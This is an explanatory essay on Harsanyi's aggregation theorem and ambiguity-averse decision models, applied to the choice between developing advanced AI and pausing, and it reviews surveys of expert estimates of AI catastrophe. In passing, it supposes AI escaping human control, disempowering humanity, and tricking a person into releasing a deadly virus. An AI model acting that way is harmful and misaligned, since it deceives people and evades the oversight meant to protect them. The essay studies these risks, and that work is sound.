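# Combining the preferences of ambiguity-averse people when the probability of AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain

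## What does Harsanyi's theorem assume about probability?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about a society whose members want different things and must choose together before anyone knows how the choice will turn out. The economist John Harsanyi first presented it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He argued that if each person and society itself handle risk in the standard way, and society respects unanimous preferences, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Utilitarian philosophers had been adding up well-being since Bentham, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took the adding for granted. Harsanyi's argument for it depends on probabilities at nearly every step.

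### States, outcomes, acts and lotteries

Suppose a government must either develop advanced AI now or pause, and only three outcomes matter: catastrophe, the status quo, and abundance. The outcome of developing depends on whether people will be able to control the technology, which nobody yet knows. A state is one possible answer to that question. An outcome is what people then get, and an act assigns an outcome to every state.

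| Act | State: AI stays under control | State: AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | abundance (utility 1) | catastrophe (utility 0) |
| Pause | status quo (utility *s*) | status quo (utility *s*) |

The 0 and the 1 only mark the ends of a scale. The number *s* has real content, and it comes from a gamble. Offer a person the status quo for certain, or else a lottery that yields abundance with some known probability and catastrophe otherwise. Her *s* is the probability of abundance at which she no longer minds which she gets. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk construct the whole utility scale in this way, so that a utility is, at bottom, a probability. Someone with *s* = 0.9 would refuse the gamble unless abundance had better than a 90% chance. (That figure is an illustration, as are all the utilities, weights and probabilities in the examples below.)

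A lottery is a list of outcomes with known odds, like a bet at roulette. An act is more like a bet on a horse race, where nobody knows the true odds. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) uses Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which an act may assign a lottery to each state instead of a sure outcome. This separates the odds that everyone knows from the states whose odds may be unknown.

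Expected utility is the average of an act's utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. If control fails with probability *p*, developing is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*, and pausing is worth *s* whatever happens. A person who maximises expected utility therefore favours developing exactly when *p* is below 1 − *s*.

### The theorem

Harsanyi's own setting contains only lotteries. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises: every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, society does too, and these rankings together satisfy the Pareto principle. Harsanyi explained in a note that by social preferences he always meant some particular individual's judgements about social welfare, so "society" need not be a parliament or a committee.

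The Pareto principle requires society to prefer one act to another if everyone does. For example, if every citizen would rather pause than develop, society must rank pausing higher. Mongin and Pivato split the principle into two parts. Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between two acts whenever every individual is. Strict Pareto requires society to prefer one act to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference.

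Given the three premises, take any expected-utility scales *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ for the individuals and *W* for society. Then there are positive weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that, for every lottery *L*,

*W*(*L*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*L*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*L*) + *b*.

Pareto indifference alone yields the formula, but it allows weights of any sign. Harsanyi used this version in 1955 and noted that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate.

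Harsanyi borrowed his postulates for expected utility from the economist Jacob Marschak. He thought two of the four were almost trivial. The postulate he called decisive is that swapping one prospect for an equally good one inside a larger gamble doesn't change how good the gamble is. Together, the four postulates make value linear in probability. For example, if the worst outcome has a value of zero, a gamble with a 50% chance of some better outcome and a 50% chance of the worst one is worth half as much as getting the better outcome for certain.

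### Why linearity forces a sum

Suppose Ann has *s* = 0.6 and Bob has *s* = 0.8, so Bob is more attached to the status quo. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use two people who receive fruit in their proof. The same steps work here if we assume for now that Ann and Bob could receive separate outcomes. We compare two lotteries that depend on the toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated lottery | both keep the status quo | both suffer catastrophe |
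| Split lottery | Ann keeps the status quo, Bob suffers catastrophe | Ann suffers catastrophe, Bob keeps the status quo |

Ann has a 50% chance of the status quo either way, worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to her. Bob's chance is also 50% either way, worth 0.4 to him. Both are therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, so by Pareto indifference society must be too.

Society also maximises expected utility. We can set its utility at 0 when both people suffer catastrophe and at 1 when both enjoy abundance. The correlated lottery is then worth half the social value of "both keep the status quo". The split lottery is worth half the social value of "only Ann keeps it" plus half the social value of "only Bob keeps it". Because the two lotteries are equally good, the social value of "both keep it" equals the social value of "only Ann keeps it" plus that of "only Bob keeps it", which is the source of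 the plus sign in the theorem.

We can now express each separate value in terms of the person's own utility. Ann is indifferent between the status quo and a 60% chance of abundance, and Bob is indifferent too if his fate is the same in both cases. So society values "only Ann keeps the status quo" at 0.6 times *w*, the value it puts on "only Ann has abundance". By the same reasoning, it values "only Bob keeps the status quo" at 0.8 times *v*, the value it puts on "only Bob has abundance". Abundance for both has a social utility of 1, so *w* + *v* = 1. The social utility of the status quo is therefore 0.6*w* + 0.8*v*, or 0.7 if *w* and *v* are equal.

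Suppose society instead scored each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off in it. The correlated lottery would score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the split lottery would score zero because someone suffers catastrophe however the coin lands. Society would then strictly prefer the correlated lottery although none of its members does. One may well think that society should care about inequality within an outcome, and several arguments in the literature on equality support that view, but society cannot do so and keep all three premises.

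The proof relied on an assumption that Harsanyi left unstated until 1992 (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Resnik with spotting it), which is that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. This assumption fails for AI, because a catastrophe that kills Ann is unlikely to leave Bob with the status quo. The theorem holds without it, but the proof then needs some linear algebra and the weights may not be unique. In this small case, we can check the theorem by hand. Suppose a lottery gives everyone abundance with probability *q* and everyone catastrophe otherwise. Ann and Bob both prefer the lottery to the status quo when *q* is above 0.8, and both reject it when *q* is below 0.6. A society that follows them whenever they agree must have its own *s* between 0.6 and 0.8, and any number in that interval is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.8.

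The weights are uniquely determined only if people's tastes differ enough. The usual requirement, called the diversity condition, is that for each person there are two outcomes between which that person has a strict preference and everyone else is indifferent. Ann and Bob meet this condition if we count lotteries with known odds as outcomes. Bob is indifferent between the status quo and an 80% chance of abundance, while Ann prefers the gamble. Ann is indifferent between the status quo and a 60% chance of abundance, while Bob prefers the status quo. If they had the same *s*, we could not infer from society's ranking how it divides weight between them. If there were a third citizen, three outcomes would not be enough to meet the condition. The outcomes would have to differ in some further respect, such as whose region gets the new jobs.

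### What the theorem leaves open

The premises don't determine how much weight each person gets, and those weights can change what society chooses. If the probability of catastrophe is known to be 25%, developing is worth 0.75. With equal weights, society values the status quo at 0.7 and develops. If Bob gets nine tenths of the weight, the value of the status quo rises to 0.78 and society pauses. Mongin and Pivato read Harsanyi's 1955 paper as accepting that each observer uses their own weights.

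The size of a weight also means little by itself. If all of Bob's utilities are multiplied by ten, his weight drops to a tenth and no social ranking changes. We can say that two people count equally only if we can compare how well off they are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons. They get equal treatment from an extra principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

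Scholars have long disputed whether the sum measures welfare at all. Amartya Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem", and Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces this objection to the claim that expected-utility theory provides only a ranking, whereas a utilitarian needs amounts of well-being to add. In defence of the utilitarian reading, Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that "well-being" probably didn't refer to a precise quantity until decision theory supplied one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, prove that if a classical utilitarian ranking extends to lotteries under Harsanyi's own conditions, the utilities it adds up must be expected-utility ones. The dispute doesn't affect the mathematics, and a government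 that wants a consistent way to combine its citizens' preferences can use the formula without settling it.

The Pareto premise can also be relaxed slightly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if society departs from unanimous preferences by no more than a small amount ε on its own utility scale, its utility function stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. His proof still assumes that every utility is linear in mixtures, so it doesn't show that the assumptions about probability can be relaxed in the same way.

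### Known odds, shared beliefs, and no single probability

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the probabilities are given, as they are in roulette. People in the theorem rank lotteries, and they all use the same probabilities because those are part of each lottery's description. Since von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out expected utility for lotteries in the 1940s, economists have distinguished problems of this kind from ones where the odds are not given.

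Outside the casino, economists usually turn to Leonard Savage. He showed that a person whose preferences over acts satisfy certain axioms behaves as if she had a probability for every state and maximised expected utility with it. These probabilities are subjective, and she need never have written them down. If Ann, Bob and society all happen to have the same ones, the theorem carries over. Write *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the shared probabilities of two states, and let an act lead to outcome *x*₁ in one and *x*₂ in the other. Then

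*a*[*q*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *q*₂*u*(*x*₂)] + *a*′[*q*₁*u*′(*x*₁) + *q*₂*u*′(*x*₂)] = *q*₁[*au*(*x*₁) + *a*′*u*′(*x*₁)] + *q*₂[*au*(*x*₂) + *a*′*u*′(*x*₂)],

where the plain letters are Ann's weight and utility and the primed ones are Bob's. On the left, society combines two people's valuations of the whole act, which is ex ante aggregation. On the right, it combines their utilities within each state and only then averages over the states, which is ex post aggregation. The two sides agree because the common probabilities factor out, as Mongin and Pivato show, and Zuber proves the corresponding formula for any finite number of people and states.

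Because of that equality, a society with shared probabilities satisfies both the Pareto principle and statewise dominance. The left-hand side guarantees the Pareto principle, since the total cannot fall if each person's valuation rises. The right-hand side guarantees statewise dominance, the rule that if the judge (a person or society) ranks one act's outcome at least as high as another's in every state, the judge must rank that act at least as high. For example, suppose a version of "develop" has a reliable off switch, so it leads to abundance if control holds and back to the status quo if control fails. Anyone who thinks the status quo better than catastrophe must rank this version at least as high as plain "develop", even if they have no opinion about *p*.

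The theorem requires people to share the same probabilities. If Bob instead believes that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the correlated lottery is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to him and the split lottery only 0.24. He is no longer indifferent between them, so the step that produced the plus sign fails. Savage's axioms imply that each person has a probability, but not that two people have the same one. Differing beliefs also cause separate problems for combining preferences, even when everybody maximises expected utility.

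Now suppose the evidence only lets Ann and Bob narrow the probability of losing control to a range from 5% to 50%. This is ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty. Developing is then worth anything from 0.5 to 0.95. That range contains both Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.8, so for each of them the better act depends on which probability they use. If they obey Savage's axioms, they pick one, at least implicitly, and so have ordinary subjective probabilities. But someone who dislikes acting on unknown odds may knowingly violate the axioms. Then there is no *p*, even an implicit one, with which she maximises expected utility, so she doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise about individuals.

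Harsanyi knew that real people violate the postulates, for example because they have a certain love of danger. He proposed using the preferences they would have with perfect information and perfect logic instead. That may work for gamblers, but it helps little with the choice between developing AI and pausing, because a citizen with perfect information would know whether AI will stay under control, and the choice has to be made while nobody knows this.

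A person can dislike unknown odds and still use expected utility when the odds are known, as in roulette. If everyone does this, and society does too, Harsanyi's argument applies to lotteries with known odds, and Zuber uses this as the first lemma in a proof about much more general preferences. Society can therefore still score the status quo at 0.7, or at whatever its weights imply. But these scores for outcomes don't yet give it a score for "develop", whose outcome depends on a state without agreed odds.

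## How well are the probabilities of AI catastrophe known?

There is no established figure for the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI. The closest thing to evidence is the estimates of researchers and forecasters, which range from 0% to 100%. This range could mean that people have definite but different probabilities in mind, or that individuals have no single probability in mind. Most surveys cannot show which is the case.

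### What researchers and forecasters say

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with the answers of 241 language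 models.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On the same question, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, as the Hungarian outlet Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across this and two other versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the frontier companies, which publish less and less at these venues.

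A low response rate would matter most if worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that such a bias didn't produce the 2023 result, because the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought only a little, or very little, about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence against this bias. But if people who have barely considered the matter give the same median as everybody else, 5% may just be what a typical respondent writes for "unlikely, though I can't rule it out".

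The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In its 2022 tournament, the median domain expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 12%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an unusually good record on earlier questions, put it at 2.13%. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a new panel for separate forecasts of the same kind of event under slow and rapid progress in AI. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

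Between the tournament and the panel, the institute also had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work through their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

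| Who answered | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
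| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Slow progress 2%, rapid progress 10% |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. AI Impacts' definition includes a future in which machines rule over a healthy but permanently powerless humanity, which the tournament's does not. The tournament's definition instead includes a disaster that kills 15% of humanity and leaves the rest in charge. The adversarial collaborators also considered the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median probability was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, both well above their figures for existential catastrophe.

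Some of the gaps remain after any such adjustment. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The institute's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives a 5% chance of a much milder event by 2050.

All these figures also measure something different from the *p* in the choice between developing and pausing, which was the probability that control fails *if* the government develops. A survey answer about "future AI advances" depends partly on whether governments will let those advances happen. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before 10% of humanity had died. Someone who reasons like this may give a low figure because she expects the world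 to pause, so her figure provides little reason to develop.

We also can't infer people's probabilities from the policies they prefer. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers felt most optimistic about a faster pace of AI development over the next five years and 34% about a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These preferences depend on tastes as well as beliefs. With the illustrative utilities used earlier, Ann develops whenever *p* is below 40% and Bob only when it is below 20%, so if both put *p* at 30%, they agree about the risk but disagree about whether to develop.

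### Disagreement between people and imprecision within one person

Suppose, for illustration, that Ann is certain the probability of AI catastrophe is 5% and Bob is certain it is 50%. They disagree, but each has an exact probability. Now suppose instead that both have read the same evidence and regard every figure from 5% to 50% as reasonable. Neither has a single probability in this case. Each has a prior set, the set of probability distributions over states that a person treats as plausible, and they agree completely because their sets are identical.

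A survey that asks for a single probability could get the same answers from people with wide prior sets as from people with precise probabilities. If Ann and Bob have the same wide prior set and each has to pick a point from it, Ann might write 5% and Bob 50%. So wide disagreement in a survey doesn't prove that anyone has a wide prior set. Agreement wouldn't prove that people have narrow ones, since people with no idea of the probability might all answer 10%.

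Imprecision is also easy to confuse with ordinary uncertainty. A person who says 10% doesn't know whether the catastrophe will happen, but she has an exact probability for it. A forecaster might give the same answers as the 2026 panel's medians, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she considers only those two scenarios and thinks them equally likely, her overall probability is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. If she can't say how likely rapid progress is, she has only a range from 2% to 10%. Her conditional forecasts are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether she is a very uncertain expected-utility maximiser or someone facing ambiguity.

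Some evidence that an individual's probabilities are imprecise comes from answers that change with the wording of the question. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of them gave the probability that this would happen by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but Grace and colleagues report that the date at which the probability reached 50% was 34 years away for the group given fixed years and 17 years away for the group given fixed probabilities.

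Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The 2024 results that Portfolio describes put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, and a 50% chance on machines being able to take over every occupation by 2098. This is odd because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys also found this gap, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains it.

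Wording affected the answers about extinction less in absolute terms. In 2023 the median answer to each version of the question was either 5% or 10%, which AI Impacts treats as a sign that the finding is robust. The claim that the typical researcher doesn't put the risk near zero is robust, but a factor of two might still matter to someone deciding whether to develop AI.

AI Impacts assigns the wordings at random, so the wording very likely causes any large difference between the groups. Many respondents would presumably have answered another version differently, which shows that their answers are unstable. This instability doesn't measure the width of anyone's prior set, because a person with an exact belief can misread a question, and a person with a very wide prior set can report its midpoint every time.

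Some individuals also give a range or a lower bound instead of a single number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known estimates, from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). Several are ranges, such as 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These ranges might be prior sets, but they might equally be compiled from remarks that one person made on different occasions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives only a lower bound of 10%, as the Czech outlet SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and considers even a 10% risk absurdly high.

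Hinton comes closest to describing ambiguity in his own words. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He doesn't seem to think that the evidence singles out 10%.

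### Does discussion narrow the gap?

If people disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, sharing that evidence should bring their views together. This could reduce some of the disagreement among AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

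The adversarial collaboration directly tested whether discussion could reduce disagreement. The participants worked together to find out what they disagreed about, but neither group moved far towards the other. Their estimates, 20% and 0.12%, still differed by a factor of more than 160. Both groups knew the other's arguments by then, so ignorance of them can't explain the gap. However, the sample was small, and the institute had chosen people because they disagreed.

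New information has shifted opinion but hasn't obviously narrowed its range. The median estimate doubled between the AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024, but in the later survey about half of the respondents still gave less than 10%, while a quarter gave 25% or more. The two surveys sampled different people, so we can't tell how any individual's estimate changed.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and experts put it at about 12%. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The two pairs of figures are similar, so some of the disagreement in 2022 may have been about how fast AI would improve, which people can observe over time. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the tournament's question did not specify any scenarios.

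Even if discussion did bring people together, they might only be conforming. The Delphi method is designed to avoid this, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how 272 experts from 37 countries used it to assess the risks of AI. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, participants rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and revised their answers over three rounds in late 2025. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but it can't provide evidence that nobody in the group has.

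### The case for calling it ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks, which people can measure, from uncertainties, which they can't. One reason to put AI catastrophe in the second category is that it has no precedent. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from how often houses have burned, but there is no record of earlier civilisations building machines smarter than themselves, so there is no frequency to start from. Estimates can be based on analogies, such as what happened to other species when humans spread, but they depend on which analogy is chosen.

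A probability can also come from a good model of how something works. Engineers can estimate the risk that a new bridge will fail, even if nobody has built one like it, because they understand steel. AI researchers had no comparable model when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) appeared. The report describes the future path of general-purpose AI as "remarkably uncertain" and finds that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced models. Its contributors also acknowledged that they still disagreed about capabilities, risks and remedies.

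Experts disagree even about single steps in a single scenario. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, says he can easily imagine a smarter AI system tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would more likely fail, because every stage has to go right in the correct order. Anyone estimating the probability of this scenario has to judge who is right, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

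The list of scenarios is incomplete too. After naming viruses and cyberattacks, Hinton added that there were "countless other ways" in which AI could get rid of us. Savage's framework starts from a full list of states, but a careful person can assign probabilities to every scenario she has thought of and still not know how much probability to leave for the rest. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, think this vagueness counts against the predictions themselves. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection is a reason to distrust the high estimates, but a confident estimate of 0.01% would also need support.

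### Can a careful forecaster always use one number?

A follower of Savage can accept all this and deny that it makes AI special. On this view, probabilities describe a person's beliefs, so they don't require a record of past disasters. If she is torn between two models, she can weight them. Suppose the chance of losing control is 2% under one model and 40% under the other, and she finds the first three times as credible. Her probability is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 40% = 11.5%. She can also give some weight to possibilities she hasn't listed, and she revises all her probabilities as evidence comes in.

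Grace makes a practical version of this argument in the FAQ. She writes that policy decisions are implicitly bets on guesses about the future, so there is no alternative to guessing. A government that pauses acts as if the risk were high enough to justify pausing, whether or not anyone has estimated it. People don't seem to find guessing impossible, either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 97% and 95% of respondents answered the two types of question that mentioned human extinction.

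The forecaster's probability depends on how she weights her two models. If she found them equally credible, it would be 21% instead of 11.5%. Bob, who pauses above 20%, would then reverse his decision because of a change in weights that neither of them could easily defend. An outsider who condenses the adversarial collaboration into one figure has a similar problem, because the figure depends on the pooling method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average of the odds, another common method, gives about 1.7%.

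A Bayesian can answer that a person can still choose weights when the choice is hard, and that we can discover her probability by offering her bets. For example, the 2026 panel also considered a smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The general public gave this 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. We can offer someone a choice between a prize if this event happens and the same prize with a known probability, and adjust the known probability until she is indifferent. Then we do the same for a prize that she wins if the event *doesn't* happen. If she maximises expected utility, and the event doesn't change how much she values the prize, her two answers add up to 100%.

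Suppose, though, that she takes every figure from 35% to 70% seriously and values each bet using the figure that is worst for that bet. She will treat the first bet like a 35% chance and the second like a 30% chance. These add up to 65%, and the missing 35 points equal the width of her range. Choices between bets can therefore reveal imprecision, at least in someone who dislikes it, and experimenters have measured this dislike in simpler settings. A survey that asks for one probability cannot detect the imprecision. The betting method also fails for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on the first bet.

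A good track record would strengthen the Bayesian's case. If forecasters' 10% events happen about 10% of the time, their numbers deserve some trust even when nobody can explain them. Superforecasters earned their name with such a record, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. Their record is a reason to take their low estimates of AI risk seriously, but those questions were very different from the fate of humanity by 2100, and no one has yet been able to score forecasts that look so far ahead.

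There is less reason to trust AI researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill. The year by which the survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A 19-year shift in eight years suggests that the early date deserved little confidence, although good forecasters also revise their views when there is news, and there was plenty in those years. The revisions didn't all go in the same direction. Researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had thought.

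Grace calls the survey's numbers rough estimates and does not recommend plugging them into a decision. She says the better response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis. A strict Bayesian would want that analysis too, but would use his best single probability if the decision couldn't wait. An ambiguity-averse person would want her choice to reflect the whole range of probabilities. The surveys don't show that she is mistaken about her own beliefs, and whether society should act on one number is a separate question.

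## How do people who dislike ambiguity evaluate a risky technology?

Economists have several models of how someone who dislikes unknown odds might still choose in an orderly way. The models go back to a puzzle about drawing balls from urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, where Ellsberg (1961) argued that in some situations many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor wish to.

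### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is black or red. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, while urn B could hold any mixture. You choose an urn and a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if it has your colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) write in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that people usually don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from urn A.

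No single probability fits these choices. Suppose Carol makes them and thinks the chance of drawing black from urn B is *b*. She would rather bet on black from urn A, where the chance is 0.5, so *b* must be less than 0.5. She would also rather bet on red from urn A, so 1 − *b* must be less than 0.5, which means *b* is more than 0.5. Her attitude to money can't explain the contradiction, because every bet offers the same prize.

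Ellsberg's best-known version uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. If people can win a prize by betting on either red or black, most choose red, which has a known chance of one in three. If yellow also wins whichever colour they bet on, most switch to black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of two in three. The switch violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts must not depend on an outcome they share. In each choice, both bets pay the same if the ball drawn is yellow.

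Ellsberg tried these bets on prominent decision theorists, who almost certainly understood them. Some, including Savage himself, stuck with choices that violated the axioms. According to Ellsberg, such people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

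### Judging an act by its worst estimate

Now suppose Carol has to choose between developing advanced AI and pausing. On the scale from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for abundance, she values the status quo, and therefore pausing, at 0.85. She has two credible estimates of *p*, the probability that control fails if the government develops. One is 2% and the other is 20%. Developing is worth 1 − *p*, which is 0.98 on the low estimate and 0.80 on the high one. (These numbers, and the variations on them below, are illustrations.)

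If Carol maximised expected utility and found the two estimates equally credible, she would use their average, 11%. Developing would be worth 0.89 to her, so she would develop.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, maxmin expected utility, instead values an act by its lowest expected utility over the prior set:

*V*(*f*) = min { E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] : *P* in *C* }.

Here *f* is the act, *u* is the person's utility function, *C* is her prior set, and E*ₚ* is the average under the distribution *P*. Carol's lowest value for developing is 0.80, so she pauses. The formula also accounts for her choices between the urns. If she thinks urn B could hold anything from no black balls to 100, her lowest chance of winning with either colour is zero, whereas urn A gives her a 50% chance.

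The model keeps most of the usual axioms but weakens independence. Suppose you prefer act *f* to act *g*, and each is mixed with a third act *h* in the same proportions. Under full independence, you must still prefer the mixture that contains *f*. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if *h* gives the same outcome in every state, a weaker axiom they call certainty independence.

They restrict the axiom because mixing two ambiguous acts can produce a hedge. Carol is indifferent between betting on black from urn B and betting on red from it. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning is 50% however many black balls the urn contains. She prefers this mixture to either bet because only the mixture has known odds. Tossing a coin between developing and pausing provides no hedge, since pausing is worth the same in every state. Her lowest expected utility from that coin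 toss is 0.825, halfway between 0.80 and 0.85.

A further axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a person who is indifferent between two acts to consider any mixture of them, which serves as a hedge, at least as good as either one. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) defines a person as neutral if she considers every such mixture exactly as good as either act. An expected-utility maximiser is always neutral in this sense.

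Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the maxmin formula holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy certainty independence, uncertainty aversion and three standard axioms: she ranks all acts consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and it respects statewise dominance. Her choices then determine the prior set uniquely, unless she is indifferent between all acts. In principle, an observer could therefore recover Carol's range for *p* by offering her enough bets. But this range needn't match the range the evidence allows, because the model doesn't separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how much she minds it. If Carol considers every figure from 1% to 40% possible but only mildly dislikes ambiguity, she might choose as if her range were 2% to 20%.

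One objection to maxmin is that it makes people too pessimistic. If Carol's highest estimate is 20%, she values developing the same whether her other estimate is 2% or 19%. A variant from the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives a weight of α to the worst case and the remaining weight to the best case. With estimates of 2% and 20%, developing is then worth 0.80α + 0.98(1 − α), and Carol develops if α is below about 0.72. If α is one half, she values developing at 0.89, the same as if she gave the two estimates equal probability. Ellsberg preferred to combine the worst case with the person's best estimate. If Carol's best estimate is 11% and she gives the two equal weight, developing is worth 0.845 and she narrowly decides to pause.

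### Averaging with a dislike of variation

Carol may think one estimate more credible than the other without wanting to ignore either. The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, allows for this. She gives each distribution *P* a weight μ(*P*), applies an increasing concave function φ to the act's expected utility under *P*, and averages the results:

*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(*P*) φ(E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]).

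Because φ is concave, each further gain in expected utility counts for less than the one before, so a fall from 0.89 to 0.80 matters more to Carol than a rise from 0.89 to 0.98. Economists explain aversion to ordinary risk similarly, by assuming that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. If φ is a straight line, Carol maximises expected utility.

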